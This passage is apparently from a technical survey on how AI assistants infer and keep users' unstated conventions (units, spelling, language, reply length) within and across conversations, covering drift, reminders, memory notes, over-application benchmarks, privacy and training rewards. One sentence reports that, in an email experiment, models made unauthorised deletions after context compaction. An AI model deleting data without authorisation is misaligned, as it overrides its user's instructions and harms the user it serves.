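| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.51 | −1.05 | 14.79 | 15.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.20 | −1.43 | 20.39 | 17.57 |

Reminders lowered the estimated level for two of the models but raised it slightly for Llama 3.1 70B. In a second experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and reminding them of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by about 6–12%.

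The evidence that something pulls models back is weaker than the negative values of b suggest. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, with no link between one turn and the next, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. Two of the three estimates are close to that. The experiment shows that divergence didn't keep growing over eight turns, but not what would happen over eighty. With reminders, b for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which taken literally implies ever larger swings instead of a stable level.

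Leins and colleagues found a much longer decline. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD telling a friend about their day at school. Every four turns, four models rated the symptoms visible in the latest part of the conversation on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by turn 28, with no sign of levelling off.

The studies measured different things, but Leins and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the contrast. A customer's requests may keep bringing up the goal, while the friend's later messages did not restate the student's persona. If so, the language of a reply should be fairly stable because each message signals it again, while a spelling preference based on one early word could continue to fade.

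### When the user really has changed

An assistant can also keep a convention for too long. The participants in *Beyond Bilingual*, who use four languages, mixed them in only 1.6–3.2% of their messages, but they often changed language between turns. In conversations about culture, they went back and forth between English and Papiamentu, a creole spoken in Curaçao. A chatbot that fixed the language at the start would have ignored these changes.

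The assistant therefore has to distinguish a user who has adopted a new convention from one who is quoting something or making an exception. The words around the new unit or language usually help, as in these invented messages from the cook:

| Message | What has changed | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| "The recipe says 325°F, is that too hot?" | Nothing; she is quoting | Celsius, with 325°F mentioned for reference |
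| "Give me this one in Fahrenheit, it's for my cousin" | The unit for one answer | Fahrenheit once, then Celsius |
| "I'm at my cousin's in Ohio until Sunday, her oven's in Fahrenheit" | The oven, for a few days | Fahrenheit until she is home |
| "I've moved to Chicago and my new oven is in Fahrenheit" | The oven, indefinitely | Fahrenheit for the oven, but still grams and "colour" |
| "Co znaczy 'soft peaks'?" | The language of her question | Polish, with the English term quoted |

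In the last message, the user asks what "soft peaks" means. The words she addresses to the assistant are Polish, so the reply should be too. Following a change of language at once is usually safe, because she can change back in her next message.

A bare figure in a new unit is weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the cook has switched to Fahrenheit. If she has, 90% of the temperatures she mentions will be in Fahrenheit. If she hasn't, 10% will be, because she sometimes quotes recipes. After one temperature in Fahrenheit, the probability that she has switched is:

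(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

A second figure raises the probability to 62% and a third raises it to 94%, if each is independent evidence. Three figures from the same recipe are not independent, so the assistant should count them as one. A statement about her own oven would settle the question immediately.

Tests of persistence can penalise a model for accepting a real change or reward it for resisting one. When the user in Ma and Liu's test tried to rename a project, GPT-4o pointed out that the original name was different and asked for clarification. That was right in the test, where the new name was a deliberate distraction, but a user who had actually renamed the project might have found the question tiresome. When a user changes something as minor as units, the assistant should normally just make the change.

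#### When a request should lapse

Some requests are meant for one reply and others for the rest of the conversation. A helpful test from Wang and colleagues is whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. "Keep your answers short" would still apply, unlike "make this paragraph shorter". Phrases such as "this one" or "for my cousin" limit a request to the current task.

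Corrections are harder to classify. If the assistant gives a temperature in Fahrenheit and the cook replies "in Celsius please", her words refer to one answer, but she almost certainly wants Celsius from then on. Wang and colleagues told their system to ignore one-off corrections and leave out anything uncertain, so it could fail to keep using Celsius. A better rule would be to make a correction last if it returns the assistant to a convention the user was already following. If it departs from that convention, as with the cousin's recipe, it should lapse when the task ends, unless the user keeps making the same request.

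### Remedies during the conversation

Developers can train models to resist drift. They can also reduce drift without changing the model by repeating the conventions during the conversation, keeping a written note of them, or checking each reply before sending it.

#### Reminders

Leins and colleagues compared reminders in 1,200 conversations. Some runs gave reminders on a fixed schedule, while others gave one when the persona's score had moved far enough from its starting level. Each reminder was either two sentences telling the model to stay in character, the full description of the persona, or a specific correction. For the correction, another model compared recent ratings of 18 behaviours with the first ones, then wrote two to four sentences about what to change.

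| Content | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | Fixed | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered by drift | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 35% |
| Full description | Triggered by drift | 38% |
| Specific correction | Triggered by drift | 87% |

None of the methods stopped the decline completely. Triggered reminders were not reliably better than scheduled ones, and they were used more often. The fixed schedule used three reminders per conversation, while the triggered method typically used four for the full description and five for the short version. One likely reason is that a triggered reminder comes only after drift is already large.

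The content mattered much more than the timing. Specific corrections may have worked better because of several features, including the ratings and the freshly written text, and the experiment didn't separate them. Still, the result suggests that "your last reply used Fahrenheit, but this user works in Celsius" would help more than "remember the user's preferences".

The effect of a reminder was also brief, which is unsurprising because each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply. With the full description on the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by 5.2 points over intervals without one. Some of that difference reflects the steep decline at the start, before any reminder.

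Restating a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. After compaction in the email experiment, repeating the instruction to wait reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100.

#### A written note

A note keeps the conventions in the model's context at every turn. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. When the software compacted the conversation into a summary, it placed the list after the summary. The list preserved 90–95% of the instructions, and the main model then followed them 93–96% of the time. Asking the summariser to preserve instructions worked much less well, keeping at most 37.6% of them in transcripts of ordinary chats.

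Rhea also keeps standing instructions apart from the rest of the conversation, but puts them at the beginning. It first looks for phrases such as "all future responses must", then uses a small model to check less obvious messages. Together with its other changes to how the conversation is stored, this raised accuracy by about one point on a ten-point scale.

Both systems would leave the cook's note empty, because she has never given a lasting instruction. A note of unstated conventions has to record inferences, and it should include the evidence for them:

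- Oven temperatures in Celsius: she said her last cake cracked at 180 °C.
- British spelling: she wrote "colour".
- Short replies: she has accepted them so far, which is weak evidence.

Recording the evidence for each entry in the note lets the model revise the entry when the user's preferences change. Without that evidence, a guess looks the same as an instruction. A correct note makes mistakes less likely, but a wrong one makes them harder to recover from because the model sees the same error before every reply. The note should therefore be short and give explicit requests priority over inferences, and the model should remove temporary exceptions when they end. Old inferences become a larger problem if the software keeps the note for later conversations.

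#### A check before sending

An assistant that checks its draft can catch a mistake before the user sees it and before it becomes part of the transcript. Ma and Liu describe a 2024 study by Harada and colleagues in which GPT-4o followed all of ten instructions only about 15% of the time. The success rate doubled when the model checked its answer against the instructions and revised it. Those instructions were explicit, so checking for unstated conventions would first require a note of them to compare the reply with.

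Simple software can do some of the checking. It can look for °F in a reply to someone who uses Celsius, compare spellings with a word list, or identify the language of each sentence. But some apparent errors are correct. A reply may quote 325°F from a recipe, and "color" is the right spelling in the code for a web page even if the programmer is British. The software can flag these cases and leave the decision to a model.

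Tone and length are harder to check automatically, so a model may need to review the draft. This delays the reply, because the review can't start until the draft is finished. The delay is probably worthwhile for a long report that the user will send to a client, but a quick search for the wrong unit is enough for a short question like "and the oven?"

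## Remembering conventions between conversations

The cook's next conversation starts with an empty transcript, without her 180 °C, her "colour" or her short messages. Unless the product has stored something from the old conversation, the assistant has to infer her conventions again or use its defaults. Many products now have a memory, which can help. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) compared agents with and without memory over 20 sessions and found that, relative to those without, the agents with memory needed fewer and fewer turns to satisfy the user.

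Suppose an assistant sends a cook a pierogi recipe with two paragraphs of introduction, and she answers "just the recipe please". To use this next month, the assistant has to recognize that her complaint is about form, not pierogi. It has to save a note of her preference and decide whether it applies only to recipes or to all replies. When she asks for a babka recipe in a new conversation, it has to retrieve the note and leave out the introduction. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same unwanted introduction, so the reply alone doesn't show which step failed. If she later starts asking where dishes come from, the assistant also has to revise the note.

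### Writing the note

In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 invented users ten preferences and wrote each preference into the conversation history in four ways. The user stated it outright, mentioned it during a conversation about something else, implied it with a device such as a rhetorical question, or revealed it only through reactions spread over several sessions. Models followed the preferences significantly less well when users expressed them less explicitly and when the history was longer. Users reveal most conventions of form through implication or through reactions over several sessions.

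The scope of a correction is also uncertain. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that classifies each correction as temporary, tied to a particular scenario, or long-term. It doesn't store temporary corrections, and it stores scenario-specific ones with the conditions under which they apply. The wording of "Just the recipe please" could fit any of the three classes. The system in *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) has an optional learning process that adds an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions. This avoids hasty generalisations, but the cook may have to make the same complaint two or three times before anything changes.

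Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, propose a record with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. For the cook, it might look like this:

- Leave out introductions | she wrote "just the recipe please" | recipes | active

The status can also be "superseded", if a later preference has replaced this one, or "retracted", if she has asked the assistant to stop using it. Deleting a retracted note is risky because the software may infer the same preference again from old messages. Qwen's system therefore never automatically restores a preference that the user has rejected. It also prevents a slow background update from overwriting a newer correction.

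Lu and colleagues trained a small model to write such records for a larger one, using the history and the current request. On multiple-choice questions that depended on a user's preferences, Qwen3.5-397B scored 53.7% with these records, 48.9% with the best rival memory system and 56.9% with as much of the raw history as it could use. When the researchers trained the small model to write plain bullet points without the extra fields, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. When they hid the current request from the small model, accuracy fell to about 40%. Selecting information relevant to the request therefore improved accuracy far more than labelling it did, though the labels also help people check the notes.

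### A notes file or a search

A simple form of memory is a text file. A model occasionally condenses older conversation into notes in this file, and the assistant reads the whole file before every reply. The file takes up space in every prompt, so it has to stay short.

The usual alternative is *retrieval*, in which software stores many messages or extracted facts and searches them for each new message. It turns every text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks the stored texts by a score such as:

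similarity = cos(angle between the new message's list and the stored text's list)

The assistant sees only the top few results. This works well for facts, and the store can grow for years.

Retrieving past text by its similarity to the current question works less well for conventions, just as a search of one long transcript can miss the cues to them. Suppose the cook said "too long, just the number" in a conversation about train times. If she later asks "how long does a babka bake?", that remark will rank far below texts about baking, although it is the one that should shape the reply.

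### Learning a user's manners over 99 sessions

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs using MemPABench, a benchmark published in October 2026. It covers 14 preferences about how an assistant behaves, adapted from *PrefIx* (2026), which had tested similar preferences within single tasks. Some are about the form of replies, such as how detailed and how formal they should be, and whether to show the reasoning. Others are about actions, such as whether to ask before sending a message. The benchmark does not cover units or spelling.

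A language model simulated four users whose preferences came from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. The researchers derived most of these preferences from transcripts and chose the rest themselves. They changed names and places so that the assistants couldn't recognise the characters. Each user had two settings for every preference, one for work and one for personal life, which made 28 settings to learn. The two settings differed for about a third of the preferences.

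Each assistant then worked with each user through 99 sessions covering four months of simulated time. The users never named a setting and only reacted to what the assistant did, for example by objecting to a reminder they hadn't asked for. In five sessions, the consequences of something the assistant did led the user to change one preference. At the end, the assistant took a short test for each of the 28 settings. It had to state which setting it was choosing before it replied, so the researchers could score the choice separately from the reply.

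The tests covered four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with a notes file, with three retrieval systems, with no memory, and with the right setting written into the prompt. Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time.

| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
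| Mem0 (retrieval) | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS (retrieval) | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Told the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The second column of percentages covers only preferences that differed between work and personal life, and the third only those that changed.

After 94 ordinary sessions and five eventful ones, the retrieval systems had gained essentially nothing, while the notes file had gained 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6). Scores with the notes file rose from about 43% to 63% for one user but only from 43% to 48% for another. With only four simulated users, the average could easily differ in a larger group.

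#### Why the search returned topics

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues examined a sample of the inputs the assistants had received when they made their choices. A preference that applied to the choice appeared in 60 of 111 inputs with the notes file, but in 7 of 334 with the three retrieval systems. Those systems had usually returned records of earlier tasks, including who was involved and when.

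In one case, a user had objected at work to an unprompted reminder. All four memories contained the objection. When a similar occasion arose, simple retrieval found the earlier reminder but not the objection, and the other two searches returned unrelated events. The assistants using these three searches all chose to contact the user again. The assistant with the notes file had read about the objection and stayed silent.

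A sensible design would therefore keep a short list of conventions that the model always reads and use search for everything else. An assistant needs perhaps a few dozen conventions for one person, so the list would take little space.

#### What the notes file got wrong

The notes file was better at following changes over time, but worse than no memory at keeping work and personal life apart. In 26.9% of the relevant pairs, the assistant applied one context's setting in the other. One user, in a personal session, asked to deal with one task at a time. In the file, this became a general rule instead of one for personal sessions, and a later correction at work became only a narrow exception. When the user raised several topics at work and wanted one reply organising them all, three of the four models dealt with one at a time in every repeat of the test.

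### Knowing the convention without following it

An assistant with the right note can still give the wrong reply. In the tests where the prompt gave the setting, a model rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply followed it, and Li and colleagues counted 4 or more as a pass. After a correct choice, 95% of replies passed for 25 of the settings, but only 60% passed for the five hardest: replying tersely, hiding the reasoning, offering a single solution, asking for missing details one at a time, and asking for all of them at once.

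On the first three, the models wrote too much. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. On the other two, the models mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions. Stating the right setting raised correct choices for these five from 33% with no memory to 96%, but the share of replies that passed rose only from 24% to 59%.

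In the OLA experiments, telling a model which language to use almost eliminated its errors, so the problem doesn't affect every convention. It seems worst where training has rewarded the opposite habit, such as writing long replies. A better memory can't fix this, but when the user wants terse replies, checking the draft's word count would catch many of the failures before the user saw them.

### When a remembered preference doesn't belong

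*Over-application* is the use of a remembered preference where it doesn't belong, even if the preference is true and current. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) distinguishes replies that keep returning to the same preference, replies that bring up something private in the wrong setting, and replies that are personalised when the question didn't call for it. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-apply preferences more.

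The clearest evidence about conventions of form comes from Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*. They gave models invented users with stored preferences for such things as a humorous tone, emoji, bold type or a nickname, then asked for 39 kinds of formal message, such as a letter to a tax official. Three annotators had agreed on which preferences suited each one. The researchers measured:

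misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences that the reply used / all unsuitable preferences

GPT-5.2 applied stored preferences where they were unsuitable at a rate of 41.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 53.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 86.5%. One loan application, for example, began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All three used suitable preferences about 88% of the time. Every model tested could list the stored preferences perfectly, so the errors were not failures of recall. Emoji and nicknames were the hardest to suppress. An instruction to use only appropriate preferences cut Gemini's rate of unsuitable use to 12.8% and GPT-5.2's to 21.5%, and reduced each model's use of suitable preferences by less than four percentage points.

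#### Irrelevant preferences

That instruction doesn't work everywhere. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built RPEval, a benchmark of everyday requests paired with preferences. For each pair, the right treatment is to ignore the preference, let it support the answer, or let it dominate. For instance, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the assistant should ignore the preference. The test set has 953 human-checked pairs.

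People recognised when to ignore a preference in 86% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 12%, GPT-4.1 in 28%, DeepSeek-V3 in 38% and the small Qwen2.5-7B in 6%, although the prompt included an instruction to judge whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people classified every one correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2–6%. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model had the lowest score for single preferences, so the pattern is far from clear.

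Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats a request as evidence of whether the user wants the preference used:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The first factor on the right is how likely the user would be to phrase the request this way if they had that intent. A person who wanted loud, rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have said so. The second is how plausible the intent is, given what the assistant knows about the user. The method has a model rank the possible intents on each factor and picks the one with the best combined rank. On failures from a commercial assistant, it handled every preference correctly in 73.4% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the ordinary prompt and 12.6% for a reminder to judge relevance.

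#### The same preference in two situations

A model could do well on some of these tests by ignoring memory more often. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) ruled this out by testing each preference twice. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the stored preference and the wording of the request the same and changes only the circumstances, so that the preference should guide one answer but not the other. In one pair, a user who accepts only single-origin pour-over coffee asks what to buy at a market counter. The user's wristband has enough credit for any coffee in the first version, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second.

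The test covered eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the models chose from four finished replies, they got both situations right in 23.6–66.4% of pairs. When they wrote the replies themselves, they did so in only 3.6–18.3% of pairs, and in 71.0–92.0% they used the preference both times. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn from the list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee somewhere else later.

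A stricter instruction reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations from 71.0% to 54.0%. Checking whether a preference is relevant to the request barely helps, because coffee is the topic in both situations. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request recommended using the preference in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

The figures for written replies leave out answers that covered both possibilities, such as "pour-over if you have the credit, otherwise the urn". Some users would have been happy with those answers, so the scores may somewhat understate how well models serve people. The preferences tested are about content, but units, tone and length raise the same difficulty because they are relevant to almost any reply.

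#### How having to answer changes the decision

The gap between how well models choose replies and how well they write them suggests that they don't use all their knowledge when writing. Jang, Jun and Lee looked for the point where that knowledge gets lost in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (September 2026). They tested four open models on material from BenchPreS and RPEval. When Gemma 4 31B only had to label each BenchPreS preference "apply" or "suppress", it labeled 99% of the unsuitable ones correctly. When it had to write the message, a judge gave it 9.44 out of 10 for leakage, which measures how strongly unsuitable preferences showed in the text.

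The researchers then had models label the preferences immediately before writing the reply. The labels usually got worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but 19% when it also had to reply. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong label more often than it failed to follow a right one.

To see what had changed, they read the model's probabilities at the moment of each decision:

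score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

Mentioning in the prompt that an answer would come next raised this score, even before the model had written any of the answer. For Qwen3.5-27B on BenchPreS, the average rise was 1.26, which multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 3.5. This would raise a preference's chance of being used from 30% to 60%. When the second task was only to print "Task completed.", the score barely rose or even fell. The models could still rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones about as well as before, but they had become more inclined to apply all of them.

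This points to fairly simple repairs. One is to measure the average rise on some examples and subtract it from each score, which raised the 8B model's correct suppression on BenchPreS from 15% to 71% when it decided and answered together. Another is to decide in a separate call to the model, then give it the finished decisions when it writes. These are the leakage scores on BenchPreS, where lower is better:

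| Model | Reply only | Decide and reply together | Decide in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

The separate call reduced leakage much less when users had only implied their preferences in earlier dialogue. Leakage remained between 4.93 and 6.22, and the two Ministral models did worse with it than when they decided and replied together. Unstated conventions are more like these implied preferences than the clearly listed ones in BenchPreS.

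The study's results also don't quite match those of RPEval, where much larger models made poor decisions even when they only had to classify. RPEval asked for three labels, while Jang and colleagues merged two of them and used different models. Having to answer evidently makes over-application worse, but it may not be the only cause.

### Terse at work, writing to a grieving friend

Suppose the cook also uses the assistant at work. She has cut two of its draft supplier emails to three lines each and written "too long" under another. One evening she writes, "Ania's mum died on Sunday, can you help me write to her?"

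If the memory contains only "the user likes short messages", the assistant may write just two lines when the user asks for a condolence message. The model will probably see the note whether it reads a notes file in full or searches its memory, since a search for help with writing a message will turn up earlier messages. A test of relevance won't stop the assistant from applying the note, but a scope will, if the assistant recorded that the three-line limit was for emails to suppliers.

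The assistant should go through its notes before it starts to write, asking of each one whether it suits a letter to a bereaved friend:

| Note | Use in the letter? |
|---|---|
| British spelling | Yes, because she spells this way to everyone |
| Emails to suppliers in three lines | No, because Ania isn't a supplier |
| No introductions or pleasantries in replies to her | Only in what the assistant says to the cook |
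| Temperatures in Celsius | Irrelevant |

The third note is easy to misapply because the reply has two readers. The cook may still want the assistant to give her the draft with little comment, while Ania should get a warm letter that is as long as it needs to be. The wording of the request is also evidence, since the cook might well have asked for "a quick text to Ania" if she had wanted three lines.

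If she then shortens the draft, that is a reason to write shorter letters to friends, or perhaps only to Ania, but it doesn't confirm that she wants everything short. No experiment here tests a case quite like this one. Yoon and colleagues used only formal messages and excluded those where the right tone depended on the relationship, such as a negotiation with a former partner. Cases like the letter to Ania are probably harder, because people would disagree about some of them.

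### What users can see and correct

Correcting a reply fixes only that reply. To prevent the mistake from recurring, the user has to change the assistant's memory, which is possible only if the product shows the memory or picks up the correction automatically. In the user study in *PAIR* (2026), which tested a conversational companion over several days, six participants said that it had incorporated their feedback. Nine described corrections that didn't last, or had eventually stopped correcting it. One participant had described some activities as occasional, but the companion came to treat them as defaults.

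ChatGPT lets people review, change and delete its saved memories, but it usually creates them without being asked. Users may therefore not know a memory exists and have no reason to look for it. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. In 96% of cases, they found no request to remember anything in the message that triggered the memory. They searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but hardly enough to change the overall finding.

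The design of the memory affects how easily a user can inspect and correct it. A user can read a notes file and delete a line. A store of several thousand messages is much harder to check, because the effect of each message depends on whether the search returns it. HabitusMem keeps no lasting notes and writes new records from the raw history whenever the history or the request changes. Deleting a record would therefore have no lasting effect unless the software also stored the deletion.

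A short page would be enough for conventions, with the assistant's guesses listed separately from what the user has asked for. The cook could see "short replies (inferred)" and change it to "short replies about cooking". She shouldn't have to visit the page to make a correction, though. If she writes "you can be chattier than this" in a conversation, the software should update the entry.

### The privacy cost of unstated habits

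The notes an assistant keeps to remember seemingly harmless conventions may contain sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of the memories, and information about the user's psychology, such as fears, desires or beliefs, in 52%. About 35% of participants had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information unless the user explicitly asks. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data 74% of the time on average. Most of the memories, 84%, were directly grounded in what the user had written, but users could still object to having accurate information stored.

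Inferring habits creates a further problem, because the user never chose to disclose them. A note that someone needs simple English suggests a limited education or a foreign background. A note that the cook's messages have recently become curt could record a low mood. She might tell the assistant to use Celsius but object to a file that describes her as a Polish immigrant. That description is a guess, and it raises ethical problems of its own.

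A memory can store a convention without the explanation for it. "Oven temperatures in Celsius" is as useful as "lives in Britain, family from Poland", reveals less about the user, and won't lead the assistant to assume anything about her taxes or taste in music. Recording the evidence for a convention makes the note easier to revise, but that evidence may be private. For example, the evidence for how she writes to friends may be a letter about a death. The record could give only the date and kind of message, which would let her find the original without copying the details into a file that the model reads even when she asks for a recipe.

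## Training models to infer and keep conventions

Reminders and notes work around a model's habits without changing them. Developers can also try to change those habits in the later stages of training, when a model learns from example replies, comparisons and rewards. These stages already affect conventions, though mostly by accident.

### Why ordinary training teaches so little of this

Many training examples consist of one request and one reply. Such examples can teach a model to answer a Polish question in Polish, but not to use Celsius at turn 9 because the user mentioned 180 °C at turn 2. They also contain few cues about the user's conventions. If the whole prompt is "how hot should the oven be for cheesecake?", the model can learn only which unit most raters like, and that unit becomes its default.

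The raters may also come mostly from one country. Suppose 80% of them are American, and every rater prefers replies in their own country's spelling. Under the usual formula for reward models, American spelling scores log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, higher unless the reward model learns to take the user's spelling into account. Nayeem and Rafiei found that 81% of the regional forms in preference and safety data were American, which suggests that real data leans the same way.

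The problem remains when the rater is a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes 66,000 comparisons judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results. Averaging reduces chance variation, but a judge that favors American spelling will probably favor it all four times.

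For mathematics and code, a program often checks only the answer, which gives the model no reason to keep its working in one language.

Training can make stray words in other languages more common. Oh and colleagues looked at models' replies to Korean sentences that included English words, and counted the replies containing characters from unrelated scripts, such as Russian letters. In the OLMo family, the share was 0.24% for the base model, 1.88% after training on example replies, 7.77% after preference tuning and 10.25% after a further stage with automatically checked rewards. The likely reason is that nothing in the training penalised these characters enough.

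### Preference tuning on contrasting replies

One remedy is to train the model on pairs of replies in which only one follows the convention. Oh and colleagues did this for messages that mix languages. They took requests from LIMA, a public set of training examples, and made versions that mixed English and Korean. They sampled several replies to each from OLMo 3.1, then labeled a reply in the matrix language as chosen and one in the other language as rejected. If the model never used the right language, they told it which one to use, then left that instruction out of the training prompt.

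The following invented pair has the same form, with Polish in place of Korean:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is 1 kg of twaróg enough for a sernik? |
| Chosen | Yes, 1 kg is about right for a 24 cm tin. |
| Rejected | Tak, 1 kg wystarczy na formę 24 cm. |

Both replies tell the cook that she has enough cheese, so the main thing the model can learn from the pair is which language to use.

The training method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. The usual loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

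loss = −log σ(β × (a − b))

a = log [π(chosen | prompt) / π₀(chosen | prompt)]

b = log [π(rejected | prompt) / π₀(rejected | prompt)]

π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy, made before training, gives to the same reply. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the gap between a and b affects the loss. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so a and b are both 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises a to 5 and lowers b to −5, the loss falls to about 0.31.

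Oh and colleagues set β to 0.1 and left out the frozen copy to save memory, so their version compares only the current probabilities of the two replies. They made one pass through 1,079 pairs in batches of 64, so they updated the model at most 17 times.

| Prompt | Right language before | Right language after |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence with Korean words | 57.4% | 66.3% |
| Korean sentence with English words | 99.3% | 99.7% |
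| English sentence with Chinese words | 32.5% | 49.1% |
| Chinese sentence with English words | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| English instruction about a Korean text | 47.9% | 43.8% |
| Korean instruction about an English text | 77.8% | 84.0% |

The discussion of these results gives slightly smaller gains for the English sentences, 7.8 points with Korean words and 15.5 with Chinese.

The gains on English sentences are large for so little training. Telling this model the matrix-language rule had lowered its score on English sentences with Korean words from 57.4% to 34.1%. But training removed only about a fifth of the errors on those sentences, and the model still chose the wrong language for a third of them. It scored close to 100% when told which language to use, so it could still improve a lot.

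The transfer to Chinese is encouraging because the training pairs contained no Chinese, so the model must have learned something more general than how to treat Korean nouns. If it had merely learned to use English more often, its score on Korean sentences should have fallen, but it didn't. The small drop on Chinese sentences fits a general increase in English slightly better than the Korean result does.

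The evidence for transfer to the harder prompts, which pair an instruction in one language with a text in the other, is much weaker. Oh and colleagues emphasise the 6-point gain for Korean instructions, but the score for English instructions fell by 4 points. Weighted by the number of prompts, the overall pass rate rose only from about 63.3% to 64.4%. The training prompts were all single sentences, so they could not show the model that an explanation should be in the language of the instruction while an edited text should stay in its original language.

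### Rewards that a program can check

A program can count words in the wrong language, so developers can reward a model for avoiding them. DeepSeek did this when R1's reasoning traces mixed languages. For each trace, it calculated:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

It added this to the rewards for correct reasoning and for general helpfulness and format. The training method, called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), had the model answer each question 16 times in the first stage and compared the rewards:

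advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies that score above their group's average more likely, as it does when assistants are trained to ask questions. If two replies are equally correct, the one that mixes languages less scores higher.

The language reward slightly lowered R1's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find reasoning traces in one language easier to read. Even with the reward, R1 could still reason and reply in English to a question in a language other than English or Chinese. DeepSeek suggests this may be because the base model had learned mainly from those two languages.

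#### How to combine language with accuracy

Later methods combine the rewards differently. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes CURE-Med, which trains models on medical questions in 13 languages. CURE-Med weights correctness at 0.65, language at 0.30 and format at 0.05, and it checks the language of the final answer. *LANG* (2026) instead gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, the format is right, and both the trace and the answer are in the language of the question. Otherwise the reward is 0.

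An invented example shows why such rewards can cost accuracy. Suppose a model solves 80% of some problems when it works in English but only 40% when it works in Telugu, the user's language. If the program checks the language of the working and the format is always right, the average rewards are as follows, leaving out format:

| Reward | Works in English | Works in Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness + language | 0.80 | 1.40 |
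| 0.65 × correctness + 0.30 × language | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1 only if both are right | 0 | 0.40 |

All three rewards favour Telugu, even though the model would then solve half as many problems. If accuracy in Telugu fell below about 34%, the weighted reward would favour English, but the other two would still favour Telugu.

An all-or-nothing reward also teaches the model little if it rarely uses the language. If only 2% of its replies earn the reward, there is a 72% chance that none of the 16 replies to a question will earn it. The replies then all have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) similarly notes that a reward for the language of reasoning works only if the model already uses that language sometimes.

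A proportional reward avoids this problem but barely penalises a stray word. One Russian word in a 500-word Korean trace lowers the reward by only 0.002, although a reader would notice it at once. A developer who cares about such words needs a separate penalty for them.

The loss of accuracy varies between studies. In *GRPO Beyond English*, models trained in several languages were 6.6 percentage points more accurate when the reward favoured reasoning in English instead of the language of the prompt. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that the French company Mistral lost very little performance with its reasoning model Magistral by combining a language reward with a small amount of multilingual data. *Think Natively* (2025) tries to limit the loss by also rewarding a trace for how well it matches the model's reasoning in English.

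#### From language to other conventions

These rewards teach a model to keep to a language more than to infer which one to use. The training program needs a target language to compute the reward, and that is easy to identify when the whole prompt is in Swahili. For an English question with Polish words, such as "Is 1 kg of twaróg enough for a sernik?", somebody first has to decide that the answer should be in English. Many of the rewards also apply to the reasoning trace, so developers should check the final reply separately.

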